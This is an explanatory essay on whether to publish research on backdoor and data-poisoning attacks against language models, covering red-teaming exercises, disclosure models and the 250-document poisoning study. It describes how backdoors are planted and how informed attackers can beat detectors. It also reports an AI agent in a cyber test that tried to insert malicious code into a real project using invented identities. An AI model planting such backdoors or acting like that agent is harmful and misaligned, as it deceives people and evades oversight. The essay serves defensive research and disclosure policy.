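USENIX Security, a leading security conference, required every submission to discuss ethics. It also expected authors to share their code and data by default and to justify withholding any of it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expected researchers to tell affected vendors about a vulnerability and suggested doing so 45 to 90 days before publication. That policy gives little guidance on a backdoor-planting method that no vendor can fix.

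Machine-learning conferences asked for less. NeurIPS required a checklist that included a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse, but authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. ICML required an impact statement, but offered a stock sentence for authors who thought nothing needed highlighting. ICLR encouraged but did not require an ethics statement. None of these rules prevented full release, and *BackdoorLLM* later appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings.

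### What withholding costs

When researchers withhold their code, other people can't easily find out whether an attack is as dangerous as it sounds. BadEdit is an attack that edits a model's weights directly. Its inventors tested it on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than those in use today, and in one test it made the model give the attacker's chosen answer at least 98% of the time. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues used the published code to test the attack on a newer model, Llama 3, where it raised that rate from 48% to between 61% and 71%. The attack was much less of a threat to newer models than the original figures suggested.

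Li and colleagues had a similar result with BadChain, which corrupts a model's step-by-step reasoning through tampered examples in the prompt. It was generally much less effective on smaller models, and its inventors agreed when the team contacted them. Without the code, defenders might have put effort into protecting models that were in little danger. They would also have had less reason to worry about the large models, where BadChain worked best.

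In the same study, Li and colleagues tested defences only against data poisoning, because they couldn't find public code for defences against the other kinds of attack. Perhaps nobody had built any, or their developers had kept them private. Either way, deployers learned nothing about how well such defences would work.

Open releases help both attack and defence research. *AutoBackdoor* reused the training set-up from *BackdoorLLM* to build a more automated attack, while Mahmoud and colleagues used BadEdit to test their detector. Withholding the earlier work would have slowed both projects, and there is no good way to tell which delay would have mattered more.

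A researcher can also withhold material from the public while sharing it with people she trusts. This allows some checking, but it favors people with connections. When Zeng and colleagues gave security teams early warning, for example, a lecturer at a small university with a good idea for a detector would probably have had to wait for the paper. Large AI developers are also likely to be among the first to hear, and they have a commercial interest in how dangerous their models appear.

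This matters because much of the relevant work happens outside those companies. Researchers at universities and academic institutes wrote most of the four papers in the table, in countries that include Singapore, Australia, China, Canada and the United States. If access to attack code had depended on knowing someone at a large developer, some of this work might not exist. It would be fairer to let anyone apply and have someone other than the authors decide who gets access. But this would take time and money, and it would still mean turning some honest researchers away.

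## The case for collaborative red-teaming

Collaborative red-teaming is a middle course between publishing an attack and keeping it secret. A red team attacks a system, a blue team defends or inspects it, and the two agree beforehand what each may do and who will hear about the findings. The argument for it is that defenders need strong attacks to test against, and that people are bad at breaking things they have built. A private exchange can provide strong attacks from outsiders without giving them to everyone at once.

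### Why defenders need someone else's attacks

A defence trained against weak attacks can fail against stronger ones, as Carlini explained in a February 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution. Adversarial training makes an image classifier more robust by training it on images that an attacker has altered. An early version used alterations computed in a single step, and the classifier learned to resist those but failed against attacks that took many small steps. Years later, the developers of TAR, a method for stopping people from fine-tuning an open-weight model to do harm, also trained against one-step attacks. Carlini assumed when he read the paper that it would fail in the same way, and it did. A backdoor detector that its developers have tuned on crude backdoors could also appear to work, then fail against more sophisticated ones.

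The developers could write stronger attacks themselves, but Carlini thinks this is hard to do well. Someone who has spent six months on a defence wants it to work, then must suddenly start wanting to break it. Breaking it also brings little reward, because conferences rarely accept papers about failed ideas.

Developers can also be wrong about why their defence works. Carlini's example is distillation, an old defence for image classifiers in which one model teaches another. Its developers thought the teaching made the second model robust. In fact, the training had pushed some of the model's internal numbers so high that the software rounded the gradient to zero. Attackers use the gradient to work out which way to change each pixel, so their attacks failed without it. Calculating with more digits restored the gradient. Because the developers believed the teaching explained the robustness,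 they had little reason to check the rounding.

Carlini says this is why companies have red teams. One person may struggle to switch between defending and attacking, but an organisation can give the two jobs to people with different incentives. He says most of the security staff he has talked to at AI companies want to know whether their defences work. This is one insider's impression, and a company's own red team still reports to the company.

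None of this requires immediate publication, because a blue team learns as much from an attack it receives privately as from one in a journal. Carlini distinguishes showing that an attack works from turning it into a weapon, and says most security researchers stop at the demonstration. In a joint exercise, the red team can give the blue team the working attack and publish only the demonstration.

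Delay may also be more useful with backdoors than with other attacks. Usually the attacker goes second and can study a finished defence for as long as he likes. Carlini points out that poisoning may reverse the order, since the attacker has to plant his data before the developer chooses how to filter the data and train the model. Defenders can also check an old model with a new detector, and the attacker can't improve a backdoor he has already planted unless he can replace the model.

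### What the teams should settle first

The research organisation Forethought proposes a way to organise these exercises in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which it describes as a rough note. Forethought is worried about secret loyalties, where someone poisons a model so that it works for a hidden goal, such as helping one person seize power. Some would be active all the time, and others would be active only after a trigger, which Forethought calls a password. It thinks such attacks could be catastrophic only with AI much more capable than today's, but that defenders should start practising now.

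In Forethought's experiments, the red team wins if it trains a model that escapes detection and then misbehaves in use. Its success depends heavily on the company's other security measures, so Forethought sorts the research by which measures the company already has.

| | What the company does | What the blue team can examine | Suggested share of new research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Audits its models, stops anyone swapping a deployed model for another, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | The data and the model | About 40% |
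| Plan B | Audits its models and prevents swapping | The model | About 55% |
| Plan C | Audits its models | A model that may not be the one in use | About 5% |

Forethought suspects that the leading developers are currently in the Plan C position. An attacker there doesn't need to poison anything, because he can replace the audited model with an unaudited one, and no detector will help. An exercise that assumes Plan A would therefore make a company in that position look much safer than it is.

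The teams also have to decide how much data the red team may poison and at what point in training. They should settle whether the red team may practise against the blue team's methods or look inside a half-trained model. The blue team might get extra computing power, the right to move last, or a description of the behaviour it is looking for. It could also win by stopping the model from doing any harm, even if it never finds the backdoor.

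These choices largely determine what the result means. A blue team that knows it is looking for insecure code has a far easier search than a bank with no particular suspicion, so the bank could learn little from the team's success.

### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose the company with the rhyming coding assistant invites a university team to test its checks. They agree to test only whether a supplier of a small part of the fine-tuning data could plant a trigger that the company would miss. The trigger produces rhyming comments instead of a security hole, so a mistake will do no damage. They write down how often the trigger must work to count as a success, who may see the results, and when the university may publish. The most likely failure at this stage is choosing a question that suits the company. For example, the test may cover an excellent filter for suppliers' data but ignore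 that half the company's staff can overwrite the finished model.

The company then gives the red team access to a copy of the model, the training software and a description of the filter. If it shares too little, a failed attack shows only that the red team lacked information. Sharing a lot teaches the testers how to beat a filter that is in use and creates another copy of the model that someone could steal. Companies have sometimes accepted that risk. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

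The company freezes its defences before the attack begins so that it's clear which version the result describes. Forethought suggests that the red team start with few advantages and gain more until it succeeds. It might begin with a hundred poisoned examples and no knowledge of the filter, then get a thousand examples, and then get the filter itself. This gives the company an idea of how much a real attacker would need. If the red team fails because it runs out of time or ideas, the company may wrongly conclude that its defences are secure.

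A test can also affect systems outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, and 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Ticong reports that one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and made up identities to win over its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards. The test wasn't about backdoors, but a team with poisoned data has the same reason to keep its machines off the internet.

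The red team should report the trigger, the poisoned examples, the training settings and the attempts that failed, but only after the blue team has inspected a set of models without knowing which are backdoored. If the blue team learns the trigger too early, it may just build a filter for those words, such as "marmalade ledger". The set should include clean models, because a blue team that flags every model will catch every backdoor.

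To repair the weakness, the company now keeps the attack fixed and changes its defences until they stop it. One of Forethought's ideas is for the blue team to plant ten triggers of its own and train them all out, in the hope that this also removes the one it doesn't know about. The experiments would need to test whether this works. Repairs can also damage the model, so the company has to rerun its ordinary tests.

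The red team then attacks again, with a new trigger and full knowledge of the repair. A company is most likely to skip this step, since it costs money and may delay a launch. Without it, the company knows only that the previous attack no longer works. If the red team keeps winning, Forethought proposes that the company add security measures a little at a time, such as tracking where its data came from, to find the cheapest one that lets the blue team win.

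### Deciding what to publish

An exercise can also help show whether a company should keep its defences secret. Forethought suggests that if attackers gain a lot by practising against a company's filter, the company should restrict who knows how it works. The teams could measure that gain by running the attack twice, once when the red team knows nothing about the detector and once when it knows exactly how the detector works.

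If the detector catches 18 of 20 backdoored models in the first round and 17 in the second, hiding it achieves little, so the company may as well publish it and let outsiders improve it. If it catches only 4 in the second round, the company has good reason to withhold the details. It also has strong reason not to rely on the detector, because employees know how it works and one of them could be the attacker. The company could keep the design private and still tell deployers that the detector fails against an informed attacker.

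If the repair passes the retest and deployers can install it, the teams can publish the attack method once most deployers have done so. If no repair passes, they could publish a warning and hold back the code and the poisoned data, or they could decide that the problem needs more people and publish nearly everything. Working together doesn't commit them to either course, but it means they choose after somebody has tried to fix the problem.

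They should agree the criteria before they see any results. Otherwise whichever side the result embarrasses will have a sudden interest in secrecy.

### Telling other developers

A method that gets past one company's filter may well get past other companies' filters. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Researchers who had found a flaw affecting several developers had been asking the team where to report it, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know these channels existed.

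A researcher who reports a flaw to one developer also can't expect it to tell the others. In a survey published in June 2026, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, was among the 32 organisations consulted. Its members could be exchanging findings confidentially, and a survey of reporting forms might not detect that.

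FLARE-AI is an attempt to fix this. It builds on a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers about third-party flaw disclosure. A tester fills in one form, with six required questions, and chooses who should receive the report. If the form names a particular model, the software adds the relevant developers, security agencies and databases to the list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system, in which coordination centres let organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of one of its Llama models.

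Backdoors fit neither scheme well. If someone poisons a popular open-weight model, the people at risk include everyone who has fine-tuned a copy and renamed it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. With a new method of planting backdoors, there may be no affected model to name. For now, the red team would have to draw up its own list of whom to notify, probably starting with the large developers and the hubs that host models, and ask a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to help with the rest. CERT has long experience with software flaws that affect many companies at once.

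The usual waiting period is 90 days. When several developers receive a report, some will finish in a fortnight and others won't have replied. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites a case in which even major providers were slow to respond to a report about a language-processing weakness. If the team publishes when the fastest developer is ready, it exposes the others' users, but if it waits for the slowest, it may never publish. A fixed date seems best, with an extension only for a developer that can say what it is still doing. The developers also need to know that date, but of the 12 reporting systems, only CERT's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has gone public or is about to.

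### Protecting the testers

A tester acting in good faith may still break a company's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of this research. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. A company could also sue testers under American laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections.

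Researchers have asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue anyone who follows its published rules for testing and disclosure. Under a technical safe harbour, it makes every reasonable effort not to penalise that person's account, and offers an appeal if it does so by mistake. In return, testers promptly report what they find, respect other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

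The wording of a safe harbour matters. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so a company unhappy with a finding could withdraw its protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. These policies may have changed since. No company can promise immunity from criminal law. The US Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but the policy is not a statute.

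Unlike someone who tests a chatbot, a researcher who plants a backdoor in a downloaded model on her own computer has no account to lose. But if she wants to find out whether a developer would collect poisoned pages from the public web, a general safe harbour probably won't cover her, because it requires testers to stay away from other people's systems and data. She would need the developer's explicit agreement and a private copy of its collection system, which amounts to a joint exercise.

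### Who controls the exercise

A developer that organises its own test can choose an easy question and friendly testers. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that it helped to know someone at OpenAI when applying to its access programmes, and some applicants never heard back. Their account rests on informal conversations among researchers, so it is weak evidence of deliberate favouritism. But a developer with a backlog of applications can unintentionally end up with a narrow group of testers.

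They suggest letting universities or non-profit organisations decide who gets access. Meta has done this with some of its social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The intermediary would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved, which might make it cautious. The developer could also still choose agreeable intermediaries, and it would still control which questions the testers study. To change that, it would have to let testers add their own questions, or at least publish the ones it rejected.

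Confidentiality creates a similar problem, because a company that dislikes a result can keep asking for more time. The simplest protection is to set a publication date in the original agreement. This works especially well if the parties also announce the exercise at the start, because outsiders can then at least notice if no report appears. The company shouldn't be able to remove the conclusion, though it can reasonably ask to remove the trigger or the code before publication.

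### Outsiders and leaks

Carlini says people trust AES because the whole field has spent 20 years trying to break it and has largely failed. A blue team of six working for a month, however well chosen, provides nowhere near as much assurance.

Developers can open part of the work to anyone. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces a project in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI examined how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure suits AI safeguards, focusing on bypasses such as jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's newly launched bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting bypasses, could be a useful strategy. They also proposed principles for running these schemes, based on AISI's experience helping to judge a public red-teaming contest.

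Bounties work better for finding bypasses than for finding backdoors, because anyone with an account can look for a bypass. Outsiders can still look for backdoors if the organisers release some altered models for them to inspect. Releasing the models would settle whether to publish them, but not whether to publish the method used to make them.

Every extra participant also makes a leak more likely. Suppose ten organisations receive an unpublished attack and each has a 5% chance of leaking it within 90 days. If these chances are independent, the chance of a leak is about 40%. A leak can be worse than publication, because attackers have the details while most deployers don't know about the attack. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The system they propose doesn't keep copies by default, but each recipient still has one.

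The teams can reduce the risk by telling most recipients what to check and giving the working attack only to those who will test a fix. They should also write the public warning on the first day, so they can release it within hours of a leak.

### When a developer declines

Almost all of this depends on developers agreeing to take part, and a developer that cooperates one year may not the next. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to let AISI test the model before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

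Nobody has confirmed the reason. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same report, says some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for AISI to be left out. It adds that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, ahead of its release.

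Ticong points out that AISI's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defences. A later test can still uncover problems, but AISI lost the chance to find them in time for Anthropic to fix them before launch. The loss would be greater with an open-weight model, since its developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

Voluntary exercises are still worth running, because earlier ones improved Anthropic's safeguards even though the company was free to refuse. But a deployer shouldn't treat a developer's record of cooperation as evidence that outsiders have tested its newest model. A law, or a contract that covers future models, would make refusal harder. Neither would necessarily have helped AISI if the officials' suspicion is right, since a British contract can't easily override a request from the US government.

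## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Developers can refuse to join a red-teaming exercise, and even after a successful one, the teams must decide what to release. That decision depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the knowledge. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this problem into smaller, easier questions. The paper is about people misusing AI, for example to mass-produce fake news, rather than attacking models. Its questions are still useful for studying backdoors, although some of its answers don't apply to them.

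### What decides the balance

Publishing an attack does little extra damage if attackers would have worked it out themselves or heard about it from one another. Researchers often stretch this argument to claim that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that claim as a reason to publish, because every team can say the same about the others. They think a researcher should ask which decision she would want the whole field to make. By that standard, the rediscovery of Carlini's attack on ChatGPT is weaker evidence for openness than it looks, because a rule for the whole field would have applied to both discoverers.

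Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Publication most helps people who have enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it. Code helps people with less skill, since an expert could rewrite it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. *AutoBackdoor* widened the zone a good deal, because its agent does work that used to require a specialist.

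Defenders gain from a paper only if they didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. How much they gain depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how widely it is adopted. Locks are much harder to fix than websites. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He said that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people expect to publish.

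### Why AI may differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

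AI researchers borrowed these arguments in a 2019 dispute. OpenAI had announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version in case people used it to produce fake reviews and news. It described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University then published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI waited several months.

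Delaying publication by a month makes sense when a patch will be ready by then. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which people have good reasons to keep.

Automatic detection doesn't fully solve this problem, because attackers can use a detector to improve their attacks. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to screen out the articles it could recognise, it performed poorly on the rest until they trained it on many of them. Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoor detector could help attackers in a similar way.

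Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. They count only the effects on security, so the general benefits of open science could still justify publishing.

Backdoors don't fit the social part of this argument, because removing one from a model doesn't require people to change their behavior. But defenders have no reliable patch for backdoors either, and copies of open-weight models are widely scattered, which would make any patch hard to distribute. Defenders have better prospects against data poisoning, because a few large developers train the models that most people use. If one of them found a good way to filter its data, it could protect millions of users without asking them to do anything.

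### What Swire and Rescorla add

The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why sensible people disagree about secrecy. In his announcement, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he contrasts the computer experts' saying that there is no security through obscurity with the military saying that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he argues that each saying suits the conditions its users work in. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise him, software flaws are hard to keep secret, and news of one prompts programmers to fix it. An army, however, gains nothing by publishing a map of its land mines, because outsiders can tell it little about them.

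One factor in Swire's model is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Someone who steps on a mine has little chance to try again, but an attacker who can keep trying will soon find out what the defender is hiding. If a backdoor detector runs only inside one company, keeping its design secret can protect it for some time, because an attacker may learn almost nothing when his poisoned documents fail to reach the model. Secrecy does much less to protect a downloadable detector, because anyone can run it a thousand times on a model at home.

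Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison with physical security. He asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" People notice a stolen chair but may never notice that someone has copied their files. His objection applies even more strongly to backdoors, which do nothing until a trigger appears.

Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), questioned whether disclosure helps even in software. He imagined a researcher who is the first person anywhere to find a flaw. If she tells the vendor, the vendor publishes a notice and a fix together. Attackers then learn of the flaw and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix, and Rescorla calls the cost of this *C*<sub>pub</sub>. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody malicious finds the flaw too. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C*<sub>priv</sub>,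 before the flaw becomes public and the other cost follows. With *p*<sub>r</sub> as the chance of malicious rediscovery, telling the vendor reduces the expected harm only if

*p*<sub>r</sub> × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

For example, if the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 80%.

Rescorla used a US government database of flaws to estimate the chance that a flaw found by one researcher would soon be found by someone else. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should have found fewer as the program aged. He sorted 1,391 flaws by when they had first appeared in the software, and examined those from 1997 to 2000 year by year. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even on the reading most favourable to disclosure, half the flaws were still undiscovered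 after about three years (the paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5). A flaw that one researcher found was therefore unlikely to be found again soon, and most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. He concluded that the data gave little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile, though he didn't claim to have shown that it was harmful.

Critics disputed Rescorla's estimate of the chance of rediscovery. Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did, and Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Christopher Cramer (2004) also thought the estimate was too low, because discoveries tend to cluster. Birger Tödtmann (2004) objected to the other half of the formula, where Rescorla had pictured a few people exploiting a secret flaw by hand. He argued that a worm, a program that spreads by itself, could use the flaw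 to attack huge numbers of machines before anyone had a fix.

Tödtmann's objection matters most for backdoors. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do relatively little damage because heavy use of a flaw exposes it, and he cited an estimate that this takes about a month. A backdoor can stay unnoticed for much longer, and even a user who sees the odd behaviour may not be able to reproduce it. *C*<sub>priv</sub> could then be larger than *C*<sub>pub</sub>, in which case disclosure is the better choice even when the chance of rediscovery is below 50%. Many backdoor papers also describe a new class of flaw, whereas Rescorla limited his conclusion to routine flaws and said that research into new classes might well be worthwhile.

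### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these factors interact. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose a researcher has found a new way to plant backdoors. Let *p* be the chance that attackers learn of it if she withholds it, and *q* the chance if she publishes it. If they learn of it and nobody has a defence, the harm is 1. Publication also informs defenders, who then prevent a share *r* of the harm. The expected harm is *p* if she withholds the attack and *q*(1 − *r*) if she publishes it, so publishing is better when *q*(1 − *r*) < *p*.

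If *q* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.5, the expected harm from publishing is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If attackers have a 20% chance of learning the attack on their own, the expected harm from withholding is 0.20, so withholding is better. At a 40% chance, it rises to 0.40 and publishing is better.

She could also share the attack privately with a few defenders. Suppose they can prevent 0.3 of the harm, which is less than the whole field could, and there is a 5% chance of a leak, which would always reach attackers. The expected harm is 0.7*p* without a leak and 0.7 with one. At *p* = 0.2, the overall expected harm is 0.95 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.168.

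| Choice | Expected harm if *p* = 0.2 | Expected harm if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Publish | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Share privately, 5% chance of a leak | 0.168 | 0.301 |
| Share privately, 40% chance of a leak | 0.364 | 0.448 |

Private sharing is the best choice when *p*, the chance that attackers learn of the attack even if the researcher keeps it secret, is between about 0.10 and 0.40. Below that range, secrecy is better because sharing isn't worth even a 5% risk of a leak. Above it, publishing is better because attackers will probably learn of the attack anyway, and publication lets everyone help defend against it.

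The last row uses the 40% chance of a leak from the earlier example of ten organisations. Private sharing is then the worst choice at both values of *p*. It is probably a little better than the model shows, because more recipients would also prevent more harm. Still, a researcher who wants to share an attack privately should choose very few recipients.

The researcher can also choose how much to publish. Suppose a warning with no method or code gives attackers a 30% chance of working out the attack and still lets defenders prevent 40% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, slightly lower than if the researcher publishes nothing and *p* is 0.2.

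The model treats attackers as one person who either knows the attack or doesn't, but publication mainly helps attackers who could use a published attack and couldn't devise it themselves. It doesn't include time, so it can't represent a 90-day delay or a defence that arrives a year after the attack. It assumes that defenders do nothing if the researcher withholds the work, although some might find the attack themselves. It also leaves out what other researchers learn from the paper and the harm done when people trust a defence that doesn't work.

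The answer depends heavily on *p*, which is the hardest number to estimate. Someone who follows Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out the chance that another researcher publishes first, which makes *p* smaller and withholding more attractive. More capable AI agents would make *p* larger. Two careful people who agree about everything else in the example could reach opposite conclusions if one thinks *p* is 0.2 and the other thinks it is 0.4.

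### What happens after a software flaw becomes public

Software at least offers some evidence about how quickly attackers respond. Rescorla cites Browne and colleagues, who found that break-ins were relatively rare while attackers had only a description of a flaw, but rose dramatically once tools for exploiting it were available. This is probably the best evidence for publishing a description and withholding the code.

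React2Shell shows how little time this can gain. It was a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, that let an outsider run code on an affected server by sending a single web request, without a password. According to React (2025), Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November 2025, security researchers at Meta confirmed it the next day, and by 1 December the React team had a fix and was working with hosting companies, before publishing on 3 December.

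Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours. Cloudflare filters web traffic for its customers, so it could see requests to a great many sites. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also saw groups linked to China exploiting the flaw within hours. But Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, says a real public demonstration of the attack began circulating only after about 30 hours. He released his own several hours later. The first attackers therefore started without a real public demonstration, although some of their early attempts may have failed for that reason.

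Cloudflare counted 582 million requests that matched its React2Shell rules between 3 and 11 December, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. It blocked matching requests by default, and many of them only checked whether a site had the flaw. Some of the most common scanning programs identified themselves as belonging to corporate security teams, which were presumably checking their own sites. The count therefore shows how much attention the announcement attracted from attackers and defenders, not how many break-ins occurred.

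Defenders also gained from that attention. React announced on 11 December that researchers had found two more flaws while trying to get past the new patches. Neither let an attacker run code, but one could freeze a server and the other could expose part of its source code. The patched versions still had both flaws, so everyone had to update again. Outsiders found these flaws within about a week of the original flaw's announcement, and might have taken far longer if it had stayed secret.

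React2Shell had the highest possible severity score and was very easy to exploit, so the speed of the attacks may not be typical. React still had good reason to disclose the flaw when it did, because the team had a fix ready and waiting would have left every site exposed for longer to anyone else who found the flaw.

### What carries over to backdoors

The speed of the React2Shell attacks depended on many vulnerable servers already being online. Publishing the trigger of a backdoor in a widely used model would create a similar situation, because anyone who could get text into the model's input could use the trigger the same day. Deployers could respond much as Cloudflare did, by blocking inputs that contain the trigger, but they would also have to block partial and garbled versions of it.

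Attackers can do much less on the first day with a new method of planting backdoors than with a newly disclosed software flaw. Someone who wants to poison a developer's training data must write the documents, get the developer to collect them, and wait for the developer to train and release a model, which could take many months. An attacker who alters an open-weight model can finish the technical work much sooner but still has to persuade people to download it. Figures for how fast attackers exploit software flaws therefore overstate the danger of publishing a planting method, at least in the short run.

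Defenders are also slower against backdoors than against software flaws. React's users could install a fix on the day they heard about the flaw, but a new method of planting backdoors comes with no such fix. Nobody has good figures on whether attackers can use a new method before defenders can counter it. The comparison with software is most useful for deciding what to release, since ready-made tools shorten the attacker's work in both cases.

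### The 250-document study

The best test case for these arguments is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study that Anthropic carried out with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It examined whether larger models are harder to poison. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so on that assumption an attacker needs more poison for a larger model. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would have been about 260 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read.

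The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

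The backdoor was harmless, meant only to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. More useful attacks, such as making the model write insecure code, often show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

The researchers tested each model on 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, as in gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not work reliably in any model, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents contained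 about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of that text would need roughly 600 times as many tokens.

The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison much. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the extra clean text. The "near-constant" result covers only a limited range of model sizes. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with leading models, and Anthropic says it's unclear how far the pattern will continue.

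Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on gibberish. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it with poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. When each training step contained a lot of poison, the attack required more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because the model has to be trained on them over several separate steps. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

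They also tested a more harmful backdoor, using fine-tuning to plant a trigger in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that made the model answer dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave a similar result. Without the trigger, the models still refused dangerous requests, and they did about as well as clean models on standard tests of ability.

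The pattern holds for at least one harmful behaviour, but only when the attacker can poison the fine-tuning data. The study doesn't show that 250 web pages would put a dangerous backdoor into a finished chatbot. Developers train a model much further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive that training. They describe earlier evidence on the question as inconclusive.

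### Why they published

Souly and colleagues accept that their paper could encourage people to try poisoning. They think the risk is acceptable because the attack was already in the literature, they haven't demonstrated one that works from start to finish on a realistic model, and they released no code or data. They also think defenders need to know that filters must cope with a small, fixed number of poisoned documents.

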